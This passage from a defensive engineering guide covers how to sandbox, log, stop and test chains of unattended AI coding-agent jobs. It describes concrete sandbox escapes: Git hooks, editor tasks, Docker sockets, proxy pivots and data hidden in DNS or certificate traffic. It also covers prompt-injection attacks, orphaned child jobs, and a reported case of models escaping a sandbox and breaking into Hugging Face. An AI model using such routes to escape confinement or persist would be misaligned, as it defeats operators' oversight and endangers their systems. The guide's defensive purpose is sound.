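These rules failed in early versions of OpenClaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) describes a flaw that let a sandboxed session start a child under a different agent whose sandbox was off, because OpenClaw didn't apply the inheritance rule across agents. Version 2026.3.1 fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 7.7 out of 10. The sibling-control flaw described earlier had a similar effect, so an operator has to check messages between existing jobs as well as the creation of new ones.

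### What related jobs can share on disk

A parent and child may run in the same sandbox. By default, OpenClaw creates one container per agent, so a child that runs under its parent's agent shares the parent's container, as do jobs that the same agent runs for other issues. A script from one reporter could leave files that affect the test of another reporter's bug. OpenClaw's `session` setting gives each session its own container.

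Separate containers don't fully isolate jobs that share a writable folder. OpenClaw's default workspace setting, `none`, gives the sandbox its own workspace. `ro` lets the sandbox read the agent's normal workspace, and `rw` lets it write there too. With `rw`, a file written in one session can remain available to the next, even if each session runs in a new container.

The operator also has to check folders mounted for all agents, because OpenClaw adds these to the folders mounted for a particular agent. A shared folder intended for a trusted build agent could therefore appear in the triage agent's sandbox.

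The image converter's harness can avoid shared folders by passing specific files between jobs. It copies the code and the approved script into job B's sandbox before B starts. When B ends, the harness takes out one text file with the results, checks the file's size and deletes the sandbox. Job C can read that text but can't open anything else the script left behind. Job D gets a new sandbox with a new copy of the approved script, so B's run can't affect the repeat test.

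### How an allowed destination extends a job's reach

A network allowlist names the destinations that a job may contact, but even a short list can understate the job's reach because each destination may be able to contact others. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that if a job can take over a listed service, it can also reach whatever that service can reach.

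For example, the maintainer might let B contact only a package proxy, a server on the local network that downloads software libraries from the internet and keeps copies. If the script exploited a flaw in the proxy, it could use the proxy's internet connection and perhaps contact other machines on the local network. The sandbox's firewall would not block this, because the only connections passing through it would be permitted ones to the proxy.

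OpenAI (2026) reported that during an internal test in July, its models exploited a flaw in a package proxy to leave their sandbox and then broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face had already detected and disclosed the intrusion.

A job can sometimes send data out through an approved destination without taking it over. Some services store whatever a caller sends, as GitHub did when it received the encoded keys in the Copilot attack. Others make their own requests while handling a connection. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that researchers used an approved server's handling of security certificates to pass data to an unapproved server.

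GitLab recommends four measures for a package proxy:

- Allow jobs to download files but not to use its administration or token-renewal functions.
- Let the proxy contact only the package registries it serves.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections or large uploads.
- Protect it as though it faced the public internet, because hostile code can reach it.

NVIDIA also recommends restricting DNS, the system that finds a server's address from its name, because a job can hide data in the names it looks up.

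All this takes work to maintain. For B, the maintainer can avoid that work by giving the sandbox no network access and installing the required libraries beforehand.

### Choosing limits for processor, memory and disk

Zheng and colleagues' measurements show why a memory limit is hard to choose. They ran Claude Code with two models on tasks that took about 5 to 11 minutes each. The agent software used about 185 MB of memory, but tests and installations often raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and the most demanding tasks reached 4 GB. These peaks lasted only a second or two. In one task, the peak was 15.4 times the average, so a limit based on average use would have stopped the task.

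Average processor use was low, at 13.2% of one core with one model and 7.6% with the other, although peaks exceeded 175%. Memory would therefore usually run out first on a machine running several agents. Resource use could also vary between runs of the same task. One task took 402 seconds on its first run and 222 on its second.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested how much spare capacity agents need. When the system stopped any task that exceeded its recommended resources, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Raising the hard limit to three times the recommendation reduced this to 2.1%, and removing the limit reduced it to 0.5%. The agents didn't solve significantly more tasks at three times the recommendation, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. With limits above that, they solved more tasks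 by using approaches that needed more memory.

Three times the normal peak is a useful starting point for the converter. The multiple comes from a benchmark of mostly demanding programming tasks, so the maintainer should adjust it after a few real runs.

Linux can apply these limits to a control group, or cgroup, which is a set of processes that the kernel manages together. It can also end every process in the group with one command, including any that start while the command is running and any that have detached themselves from B's script. Deleting a virtual machine likewise ends every process inside it.

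A limit on the number of processes stops a script that keeps starting copies of itself. In a change to OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software, mjamiv (2026) set the default at 2,048 processes per sandbox. That is more than a script needs to run one converter on a few images.

### The sandbox for jobs B and C

The harness stays outside both sandboxes, calls the model and holds the model provider's key. Only the approved script or the file tools run inside. NVIDIA advises sandboxing the whole harness, but this one is small, has no plug-ins and loads no configuration from the project. An off-the-shelf harness with those features should run in a sandbox too, with a proxy to hold the key.

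| Setting | B, reproduction | C, fix |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A new virtual machine for each run | A new container for each attempt |
| What runs inside | The approved command and script | File-reading and editing tools, without a shell |
| Files | A read-only copy of the code and one temporary folder | A writable copy of the code, except for agent configuration files |
| Network and credentials | None | None |
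| Processor | 2 cores | 1 core |
| Memory | 3 GB | 1 GB |
| Processes | 256 | 64 |
| Disk space for new files | 2 GB | 1 GB |
| Time | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

B's memory limit is based on an assumed peak of about 1 GB during the converter's normal tests. C needs less memory because it only reads and edits files. If the maintainer later approves tests of C's code, those tests should run in a new copy of B's sandbox, since C's code may be as dangerous as the reporter's script.

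The workstation runs at most two jobs at once, so two copies of B could use up to 6 GB of memory and four cores. The maintainer could keep working on a machine with 16 GB and eight cores. The disk limit doesn't include the installed system and libraries, which took up 2.9 to 17.3 GB per image in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but several runs can share one read-only copy.

If B runs out of memory, its virtual machine stops, but the harness keeps the model's conversation. The job can still report that the script reached the limit, which may be useful evidence. If the agent had been running inside the virtual machine, it would have lost its conversation.

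These settings rule out some legitimate work. B can't reproduce a crash that happens only when the converter downloads an image, needs a graphics card or runs on a different operating system. It also can't confirm a report that a certain file makes the converter use 10 GB of memory, although it can show that the converter exceeded 3 GB. C can't download a newer version of a library, run a code formatter or update the project's instructions for agents.

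The maintainer can allow some of these tasks by changing the sandbox for a single run, for example by raising B's memory limit to 12 GB while no other job is running. For a bug that depends on the network, the maintainer could put a small test server with the image inside B's virtual machine. A crash that happens only on Windows would need a Windows virtual machine or a separate computer.

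## Keeping files and services from starting jobs outside the sandbox

A sandbox confines the programs that run inside it, but the files they write can stay on the host after the programs end. Coding agents are often allowed to edit the real project folder instead of a copy. If the maintainer gives job C this access, C could leave a file there that the editor, Git or a scheduler later runs outside the sandbox with the maintainer's full rights.

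Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a vulnerability much like the Git hook in the converter example. PolicyLayer's *Cursor Sandbox Escape via Git Hooks* describes how hostile text could lead the sandboxed agent to write a hook, which would then run with the developer's full rights at the next commit. Cursor 2.5 fixed this in February 2026 by restricting the agent's access to Git's configuration files.

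*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) reports tests of 74 attacks on coding agents. A sandbox around the agent's commands blocked 18 of them. In eight others, the agent left files for later use, and all eight succeeded when the developer ran those files outside the sandbox.

### Seven escapes in four coding tools

In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven findings of this kind. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) sorts them into four groups.

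| Group | Product | What ran outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-list with gaps | Antigravity | A program started through an operation missing from the list | Google lowered the severity |
| Project settings that are really code | Cursor | A hook in a settings file | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Project settings that are really code | Cursor | A changed Python interpreter, which the editor's Python extension ran | Fixed |
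| Project settings that are really code | Cursor | A program named in Git settings, in a folder not called `.git` | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Project settings that are really code | Antigravity | An editor task | Google lowered the severity |
| Command judged safe by name | Codex CLI | A program named in Git's settings | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Privileged local service | Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI | A container started through Docker | Only Cursor issued a fix |

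On a Mac, the Seatbelt profile for Antigravity, Google's coding editor, allowed every operation except those on a list. The agent could use a gap in that list to have macOS start a program outside the sandbox. *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026) recommends a profile that forbids everything except what the agent needs. Such a profile is harder to write and breaks some tasks at first, but an omission usually causes a failed task instead of an escape.

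The Cursor hook flaw came from a compatibility feature that accepted hook settings written for Claude Code, including a command to run when the agent's turn ended. The settings file was inside the project, so the sandboxed agent could write it, and Cursor then ran the command outside the sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, suggests either asking the user to approve the exact command or running hooks in the agent's own sandbox. Running them in the sandbox suits an unattended job better, because nobody is there to approve the command.

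OpenAI's Codex CLI had a list of supposedly harmless commands that could run outside the sandbox without approval. One was a Git command that normally displays a commit, but Fogel (2026) explains in *GitPwned* that it also has an option to write to a file. An attacker could use this option to change Git's settings so that the user's next routine Git command would run the attacker's program.

The first reviewers of Fogel's report couldn't reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel argued that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and no other control would have stopped the command. OpenAI released a fix on 4 February, four weeks after the report. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex now checks a Git command's options and asks for approval unless the command is read-only.

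The Docker finding affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, whose sandbox profiles already denied operations by default. With network access on, an agent could use Docker's socket to ask its background service, which runs outside the sandbox, for access to the user's whole home directory. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the three vendors responded differently. Cursor issued a fix. OpenAI paid for the report but classed it as informational, because Codex denies access to such sockets unless the user allows it. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk. Pillar's summary table lists the issue as fixed, which is true only of Cursor.

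Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, so it benefits if buyers think the problem is widespread. Its demonstrations mostly opened a calculator app, and they don't show that attackers have used these flaws. But the vendors' responses support the technical claims. Cursor published advisories, OpenAI paid for two reports, and Google accepted as valid both reports Pillar sent it.

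Other researchers had found similar problems earlier. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) got five of the eight coding agents they examined to run arbitrary commands without the user's approval. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found that a hostile project's settings files could run commands when someone opened the project in Claude Code.

### Google's reply and jobs that run unattended

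Google lowered the severity of both Antigravity findings because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing hostile instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported in July that Google had not patched either one.

This reply is reasonable for someone using Antigravity at a desk. The Seatbelt attack worked only if the user had turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and allowed commands to run without approval. The editor-task attack worked despite Secure Mode, but nothing ran until the user reopened the project.

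It is much weaker for a chain like the image converter's. The maintainer already trusts their own repository, so a stranger only has to open an issue there. An unattended job also has to run commands without asking for approval. If such a job left a malicious editor task in the project folder, the attacker would only have to wait for the maintainer to open the project, which probably happens every working day.

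A trust prompt may not appear when nobody is present. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reports that Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder in unattended runs, so a stranger's pull request could supply settings that ran code. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 10.0, the maximum score.

Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has ignored a project's settings until the operator marks the folder as trusted. In an automated workflow, the operator does this in advance by setting a variable. If strangers can supply the workflow's input, Google advises operators to harden the workflow first, because the variable applies to every later run.

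Antigravity is a different product, and Google may have rated its flaws for interactive use. Those ratings may not apply to unattended jobs.

### Listing what the host does with the job's files

The map of the converter's chain already records what each job can write, what reads it and with whose rights. To protect the host, the operator can extend the map and act on it in four steps:

1. For every place the job can write, including the clipboard, add the host programs that read it and note when they do so.
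2. If one of those programs could run what the job writes, block the job from writing there or make the place read-only.
3. Close the job's access to services on the host.
4. Move results to the host only as a copy that someone has reviewed.

The table applies the first two steps to the converter. Many entries come from Docker's *Isolation layers*, which lists project files that can run code during ordinary work.

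| What a job might write | What uses it outside the sandbox | When | Rule for the converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git hooks and Git's settings | Git, and editors that run Git in the background | At a commit, or when the editor scans the project | Keep the maintainer's `.git` folder out of every sandbox |
| Editor tasks, such as `.vscode/tasks.json` | The editor | When the maintainer opens the project | Block changes |
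| Agent settings, such as `.claude/` and `.codex/` | Coding agents | When a session starts or a turn ends | Block changes |
| Agent instructions, such as `AGENTS.md` and skill files | The next agent that works in the folder | When it loads the project | Block changes |
| Pipeline files, such as `.github/workflows/` | GitHub Actions | After a push | Block changes |
| Build files | Build tools and package managers | At the next build or installation | Block changes |
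| Source code and tests | The converter and its test program | At the next build or test | Allow changes, but run them only in a sandbox until the maintainer accepts them |
| A Python environment | The editor's Python extension | When it looks for interpreters | Delete it with the sandbox |
| Scheduler entries | The system's scheduler or the agent's own | At the scheduled time | Let only the harness write them |
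| Startup items and files such as `~/.zshrc` | The operating system or the shell | At login, or in a new terminal | Give jobs no access to the home directory |

A rule that protects only existing files would let C create a `.vscode` folder if the converter has none, so the rule has to block creation too. The operator also can't rely on names alone, since one of the Cursor attacks used a Git folder with a different name. Docker warns that a file in the project may be a hard link, a second name for a file elsewhere on the disk, so an agent that can edit the project can also change the outside file. Giving the job a separate copy of the code avoids both problems.

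One altered agent instruction file could influence many later jobs, a risk that is easy to underestimate because these files contain ordinary text. In all eight agents that Lee and colleagues studied, the harness added the project's rule files to every request, and in seven it did so without notifying the user.

NVIDIA's rule against agents changing their own configuration files applies even if the user approves the change. The user has to edit the files by hand, which is stricter than Cohen's suggestion of a dedicated prompt for each hook.

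The maintainer can also change the programs that read these files, for example by turning off automatic tasks in the editor. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, considers this the lasting fix, because a list of forbidden files will always miss one. In the Antigravity attack, however, the agent could turn automatic tasks on through the project's own settings, so the maintainer also needs to block changes to those settings.

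### Closing access to local services

A service on the host can carry out work for a job without reading any of the job's files. Besides Docker, Cohen and colleagues mention package managers, build services, cloud command-line tools, phone emulators and local databases. The operator has to find out whether the job can contact each of these and what each would do on request.

A virtual machine with its own Docker service closes the route through the host's Docker, but Docker's sandboxes, which work this way, leave some other connections to the host:

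- The sandbox can use the host's SSH agent, a program that holds login keys, by default. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can ask the agent to log in to another machine or sign data.
- Some tool servers run on the host, even when an agent in the sandbox uses them. If one starts a container, it uses the host's Docker service.
- A sandboxed process can write text to the host's clipboard, so a user who pastes into a terminal without checking could run the attacker's command.

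The maintainer should give jobs B and D no access to the SSH agent, tool servers or clipboard. Neither job needs them to run a script on a few images. Cutting off the network isn't enough, because a program can often reach a local service through a socket file in a shared folder.

### Moving results out through a reviewed copy

Job C has to deliver new code, so its sandbox can't keep everything in. The harness can give C a copy of the code without Git's folder, and move the result to the host like this:

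1. When C ends, the harness compares C's files with the original ones. It doesn't run Git on C's copy, because Git can start programs named in a project's settings.
2. It rejects links, oversized files and any change outside the source and test folders.
3. It shows the maintainer the remaining changes as plain text, without opening the project in an editor.
4. If the maintainer accepts them, the harness puts exactly those changes on a new branch in a clean copy of the repository.

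The maintainer has to read the changes before an editor or another agent opens them, because the review tool can run malicious settings. Lumia Security found that Cursor's command for reviewing pull requests could bring a stranger's hook settings onto the reviewer's machine and run them.

Some agents need to use Git. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a setup in which the sandbox has a read-only view of the host's repository. The agent makes its own clone and works there, and the user fetches the results by hand at the end of the day. Fetching downloads the agent's commits without changing the user's working files, and it doesn't copy the clone's hooks or Git settings. Docker's clone mode is similar.

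This is safer than copying the agent's whole folder. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* describes attacks, disclosed by Manifold Security in September 2026, in which several coding agents ran a program named in a hostile repository's settings before any safety check. Goose, Claude Code and Cursor had patches for the main flaw when Manifold published its findings, but attacks still worked on Codex and three others. An ordinary clone, fetch or pull didn't trigger the flaw.

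Fetched files can still be unsafe. An ordinary commit can include an editor task or altered build file, which will appear in the project folder when the maintainer switches to that branch, so the harness has to check which files changed. Clone mode also lets the agent read everything in the original folder, including passwords in an untracked `.env` file, so the maintainer should keep such files elsewhere.

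### The files job B leaves for 02:00

In the maintainer's first design, jobs B and D both worked in the project folder. The script that B ran in the afternoon could change a test there, and D would run the changed test at 02:00. Each job would be doing what the maintainer intended, so checking them separately might not reveal the problem.

*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of a leak through a shared folder. One ordinary developer tool checks a settings file and writes a report that includes passwords to a temporary folder, and another sends the report over the network.

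The new design removes the shared folder, but the maintainer should check each thing that could still connect the two runs.

| What B might leave | How it could affect the 02:00 run | What prevents this |
|---|---|---|
| An altered script | D runs it in place of the approved one | The harness supplies its saved copy and checks the hash |
| An altered test or library | D loads it during the test | The harness deletes B's sandbox and builds D's from clean files |
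| An `AGENTS.md` or skill file | D's model follows it as the maintainer's guidance | D loads only the instructions stored in the harness |
| A scheduler entry | The host runs another program at 02:00 | B can't write to any scheduler |
| Text in the test results | D's model reads it and follows an instruction | D doesn't receive B's results |

The last row matters because a hostile script can print anything. Bouras and colleagues classify command output as untrusted for this reason, along with project documentation and comments in source code. D doesn't need B's output to repeat the test. The harness can compare the two results using only whether each run crashed, finished or reached a limit. A hostile script can still fake a crash, but that would only produce a wrong answer about the bug.

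### What locked files prevent

These rules also block useful changes. Suppose the converter crashes because of a fault in an old image library, and the fix is to require a newer version. C can't make this fix because it involves changing a build file, but it can describe the change in its report for the maintainer to make by hand. This protects the project only if the maintainer understands the change, because copying a hostile line from the report would have the same effect as letting C write it.

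C also can't add a test to the project's automated pipeline or make a code formatter run at each commit. An operator who wants an agent to do this kind of maintenance should create a separate job that a trusted person starts and whose input contains no text from a stranger's issue.

Locking settings can also interrupt existing work. According to OSV's advisory, workflows that rely on Gemini CLI's automatic trust will stop loading their project settings until someone updates the workflows. The release that made this change also began enforcing command lists that an earlier mode had ignored, which may cause some workflows to fail silently. The operator of a nightly job might not notice such a failure for days.

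The maintainer also loses some convenience. With automatic tasks off, they have to start some builds themselves, and they can no longer watch C's edits appear in the editor. C also works from the code as it was when the job began, so its fix may conflict with the maintainer's later changes.

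## Recording, stopping and testing a chain of jobs

If something goes wrong at 02:00, the maintainer has to work out which job caused it, what started that job and what else the chain left behind. The log of a single run can't show this. Job D's log would show a scheduler starting a script, but not the stranger who wrote the script or the approval that covered it. The harness therefore needs a lineage record that links each job to its parent and to the event that began the chain.

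Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of what happened from a record of what caused it. The second kind has to include the link between two steps, recorded when the later step runs, because it may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. They also point out that a full record of who acted on whose behalf is also the chain of delegation, so one record can serve both purposes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a reviewer should be able to find out about a task that several agents handled: why it happened, which source, model, memory, permission and tool it involved, who approved it, and what changed. To show why the task happened, the paper's record stores the source of the instruction at every handoff. In the paper's example, agents summarise an instruction twice and the record still shows that it came from retrieved content, so the reviewer doesn't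 have to read three agents' transcripts.

Suppose a stranger opens issue 57 at 14:05, and all four of the image converter's jobs run. Every entry in the record contains the chain's identifier, the event and the stranger's account name. The rest might look like this:

| Field | A, triage | B, reproduction | C, fix | D, re-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14:05 | 15:30 | 16:10 | 02:00 |
| Parent and depth | None, 0 | A, 1 | A, 1 | A, 1 |
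| Authoriser | The admission rule | The maintainer, at 15:28 | The maintainer, by adding the label | A fixed rule, under the 15:28 approval |
| Stranger's material used | The issue | The script | The issue and B's results | The script |
| Rights granted | issue, search, reply | code, script, scratch | issue, code, branch | code, script, scratch |
| Left for the chain afterwards | 3 jobs, $6.23 | 2 jobs, $5.96 | 1 job, $2.09 | 0 jobs, $1.82 |
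| Files and schedules created | A reply and a request for B | A results file | A branch | A results file |

The harness adds its own action to the record too: at 15:28 it created the scheduler entry for D. With all this, the maintainer can answer several questions without reading a transcript:

- Who caused the 02:00 run? D's parent is A, and A's event is the stranger's issue.
- Who allowed it? The maintainer did, when approving B.
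- Did a stranger's text influence the new branch? Yes, through the issue and B's results.
- What does a stop have to reach? Every job and scheduler entry with this chain's identifier.
- What needs inspection? Everything in the last row.

The harness should write a job's entry before starting the job and add the outcome later. If it wrote the whole entry afterwards, a crash could leave a running job that appears in no record. The entry should also include the script's hash and the versions of the model and the policy.

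Even a complete record doesn't always show who or what was at fault. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives three reasons why it can be hard to trace a harm to its cause. The record may have gaps, the decisive step may be hard to find, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better records help mainly with the first two. For the third, an organisation can decide in advance who is accountable for the system as a whole.

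Reid and colleagues also want a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent, so that two runs of B for different issues don't share a history. They warn that shared credentials can make it impossible to trace an action to a responsible person.

### How GitHub links related runs

GitHub's `gh aw logs` command for Agentic Workflows can produce a record of this kind. GitHub's *Cost Management* explains that the command groups related runs into "episodes" and lists the parent-child links between the runs as "edges", so an operator can see the total cost of a task that started several workflows. GitHub's *Agentic Observability Kit* also analyses episodes, because a delegated run is easy to misread on its own.

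But GitHub describes these links as inferred. GitHub's *Orchestration* advises operators to pass an explicit tracking identifier when workflows need shared context. A harness that starts every job itself can store each job's parent.

Proving the links to someone else is harder. Each agent can sign its part of the chain, but Surapani and colleagues note that this works only if every agent takes part. *AI Identity* (2026) says that current protocols can't cryptographically prove which person authorised an agent's action three or four steps down a chain. It also cites a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between their agents. Signatures would add little for four jobs under one harness, but they matter when a chain crosses between organisations that don't trust each other's records.

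### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the record can hide what it did. Agentic Workflows logs activity at each boundary the agent has to cross:

| Where GitHub logs | What it records |
|---|---|
| Firewall | Network activity and its destinations |
| Model proxy | Details of requests to the model and its responses |
| Tool gateway and tool servers | Tool calls |
| Agent's container | Sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables |

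The first three run outside the agent's container. According to GitHub's *Artifacts*, the firewall's records go into a separate upload from the agent's own output, together with a snapshot of the network policy. Someone investigating months later needs the snapshot to know which rules applied at the time. GitHub also cautions that its token-usage files come from the agent's runtime, so they aren't sufficient evidence that a trusted budget limit caused a failure.

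On the maintainer's workstation, the harness keeps the record outside both sandboxes, and no job has a tool that can write to it. But a program running under the maintainer's account could still change the record, so the harness should also send each entry to another machine, using a credential that can add entries but not alter or delete them. GitHub's *OpenTelemetry* describes a similar option, which exports traces of each run to an outside service.

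A fault in the record can look like an absence of activity. GitHub's reports count how often a workflow follows up on its own output, but the count falls to 0 when the file that links the two is missing or invalid. Its helper for adding custom trace entries also returns without an error if the run has no valid trace identifier. If the harness numbers its entries, a gap in the numbers will show that one is missing.

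Logs can also contain the stranger's text. GitHub lets agents read workflow logs through a tool, and suggests a scheduled agent that uses them to propose cheaper settings. An injected instruction could reach that agent through the logs, so the agent needs its own row in the map. It can track cost trends with GitHub's compact usage data, which includes the number, size and outcome of tool calls but not their content.

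### Stopping a chain in the right order

A maintainer who notices something suspicious may want to look at the files first, but jobs could continue to change them during the inspection. The steps should go in this order:

1. **Block new triggers.** The harness stops accepting events and marks the chain as stopped. It must check this mark in the same indivisible step that reserves a place for a new job.
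2. **Cancel the whole tree.** The harness ends every job in the chain and shuts down its sandbox, then lists the running jobs again to confirm that none remain.
3. **Remove scheduled jobs.** The harness deletes the chain's scheduler entries and cancels its unused approvals. For issue 57, this prevents the 02:00 run.
4. **Revoke credentials.** The maintainer revokes every credential that a job could have read, then tries each old one to confirm that the service refuses it. Cline's staff deleted the wrong token, a mistake that this test would have revealed.
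5. **Inspect what the chain wrote.** The record gives the comments, branches and files to check. The maintainer also compares hooks, editor tasks, startup files and scheduler entries on the host with clean copies, because a job that escaped wouldn't have recorded its changes.

If there is evidence that someone is using a stolen credential, the maintainer should revoke it immediately. The converter's jobs can't normally read credentials, but if a job may have escaped its sandbox, the maintainer has to treat every key on the workstation as exposed.

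Withdrawing a job's rights isn't enough to stop it. The harness can refuse A's next tool call, but B's script makes no tool calls while it runs, so the harness has to shut down B's virtual machine. It can save a copy of the machine's disk first, for inspection on a computer that holds nothing valuable.

### Children that outlive their parent

An orphaned job is a child job that keeps running after someone has stopped its parent. Reid and colleagues warn that such jobs can run unseen because the operator believes the work has ended. They recommend that stopping a parent also stop its children, and that every child have a time limit in case the stop signal fails.

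In OpenClaw, whether the children stop depends on how the parent ended:

| What happens to the parent | What happens to its children |
|---|---|
| It finishes, pauses or times out | They continue |
| The user explicitly stops its run | OpenClaw cancels them and their descendants |
| The user sends `/stop` in its chat | OpenClaw cancels all active children of that chat, and their descendants |
| A program calls `chat.abort` without naming a run | They continue |
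| OpenClaw's control program restarts | Interrupted children can resume |

The last row means that restarting the computer isn't a reliable way to stop a chain. An explicit stop is final, but a child interrupted by a restart can resume once OpenClaw confirms that the original user still has the necessary access. If the user logged in with a shared token or password, changing it prevents the work from resuming. Step 4 can therefore keep a child that step 2 missed from resuming.

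An explicit stop in OpenClaw also ends ordinary commands that the children started, but not those that an agent deliberately started with `background: true`. An operator has to find these separately or run them in a sandbox that ends every process inside it.

After `/stop`, OpenClaw reports how many child jobs it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and it treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. The operator can then look for the remaining jobs and try again. Similarly, if OpenClaw can't cancel all the child jobs when a user resets a conversation, it reports a failure and keeps the conversation. A successful report doesn't guarantee that all the cleanup finished immediately, so the operator should also check for running processes.

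In GitHub, a workflow started with `dispatch-workflow` can keep running after its parent ends, while one started with `call-workflow` has to finish before its parent does. The second is easier to stop, but doesn't suit work that needs to continue after the parent ends.

### Seven tests before the system goes live

The maintainer should test each limit before accepting a real issue. A capable model may decline to make a forbidden request, which would leave the limit untested. For most of these tests, the maintainer should replace the model with a simple program that always makes the forbidden request, and check that the limit holds.

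| Test | What the maintainer does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged event | Sends a copy of a GitHub request with one character changed | The harness refuses it before calling the model, and no job starts |
| Repeated event | Sends one valid request twice, first in sequence and then simultaneously | One triage job and one reply each time |
| Payload that asks for a scheduled job | Opens an issue that asks for a nightly check, and has the stand-in for A request one | The harness refuses, and the scheduler's entries don't change |
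| Child that asks for more rights | Has B request network access, then try to contact a test server | B starts without network access, and the server receives nothing |
| Chain one level too deep | Has B request a child at depth 2 | The harness refuses, and the job counter doesn't change |
| Write to a file the host executes | Has C try to create an editor task and a Git hook | The sandbox blocks the write or the harness rejects C's result, and neither file reaches the host |
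| Stop in mid-chain | Stops the chain while B is running and D is waiting | B's virtual machine ends, D's entry disappears, and nothing runs at 02:00 |

Each test needs a matching case that should succeed. A harness that refused every request would pass most of the table, so the maintainer also has to confirm that an unaltered GitHub request starts job A and that an approved script runs. The "repeated event" test needs a new issue number for its second part, because the harness will already have stored the first one.

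Test results should come from the state of the system rather than the agent's report. Isbarov and colleagues did this in GitInject wherever they could. For example, their evaluator checked whether an attack had moved a release tag by comparing the tag before and after the run, a comparison that an injected instruction couldn't influence.

Reid and colleagues also recommend introducing faults where one agent hands work to another, such as a missing child or a corrupted result. To test the mid-chain stop, the maintainer can deliberately make one cancellation fail. The harness should then report the job it couldn't stop and keep the chain blocked. The maintainer can also restart the harness mid-chain to confirm that the counters and the stop mark survive.

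People need testing too. Reid and colleagues suggest placing known bad requests among those sent for approval to measure how many the reviewer catches. They also suggest giving someone the records of a finished chain and asking them to explain what happened and where they could have intervened. If that person can't trace the 02:00 run to issue 57, the records need improving.

### What simulated tests missed

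A simulation would be quicker and safer than a live test, but it may leave out details that decide whether an attack works. Isbarov and colleagues compared GitInject's live results with three simulators that researchers use to test agents: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Of the 69 attack channels they used, each combining an attack, a model and a task, 14 succeeded in live workflows and 55 failed.

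| Simulator | Successful attacks it missed | Failed attacks it predicted would succeed | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The two simulators with the highest agreement detected no successful attacks. They scored 79.7% because most attacks failed in reality, and a program that always predicted failure would have scored the same.

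The simulators missed attacks because their imitation shell didn't contain everything a real GitHub machine does. GitHub's download step can save a token in the project folder. When a model followed an injected instruction to read that token, the simulated shell returned nothing, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. On the real machine, the same command returned a working token. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it didn't reproduce the sandbox and network rules that blocked attacks it counted as successful.

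These percentages don't measure how well the simulators work in general. The researchers built the test from ten attack tasks, six of which depended on files, credentials or settings that exist only on a real machine. They acknowledge that the simulators weren't designed for this use and that adding those details would narrow the gap. The sample of successful attacks is also small, so the 95% interval for AgentDojo's miss rate is wide, from 45.4% to 88.3%.

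Live tests can also mislead if they use the wrong account. In one case, an attack on an agent that repairs failed builds succeeded in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers repeated it from an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because it requires a piece of information that GitHub omits when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project. They dropped the attack from their results.

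The maintainer should therefore run the tests with the real harness, sandboxes and settings, but in a temporary repository. An account with no special rights should open the issues. The tests can use fake credentials, so that a failed test doesn't expose anything valuable.

### How many clean runs are enough

A test that includes the real model needs many runs. The 43.4% that Isbarov and colleagues calculated for an attack that failed in all five runs comes from the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a rate from a limited number of trials. If an attack never succeeds in *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is:

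highest plausible rate = 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

The number 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual value for a 95% interval. For five runs, the result is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. To bring it below 1%, the maintainer needs:

*n* > 3.84 × (1 / 0.01 − 1) ≈ 380.3

That means 381 runs without a single success.

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43.4% |
| 30 | 11.4% |
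| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | Just under 1% |
| 3,838 | Just under 0.1% |

At the estimated $0.27 per triage job, 381 runs would cost about $103 and test one wording of one attack on one version of the model. The calculation assumes independent runs and a constant success rate, but a real attacker can choose a wording that the maintainer never tested.

Even a 1% attack success rate could be too high. If an attacker used up the daily budget of 37 triage jobs, and each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success that day would be about 31%.

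### Why fixed limits are easier to verify

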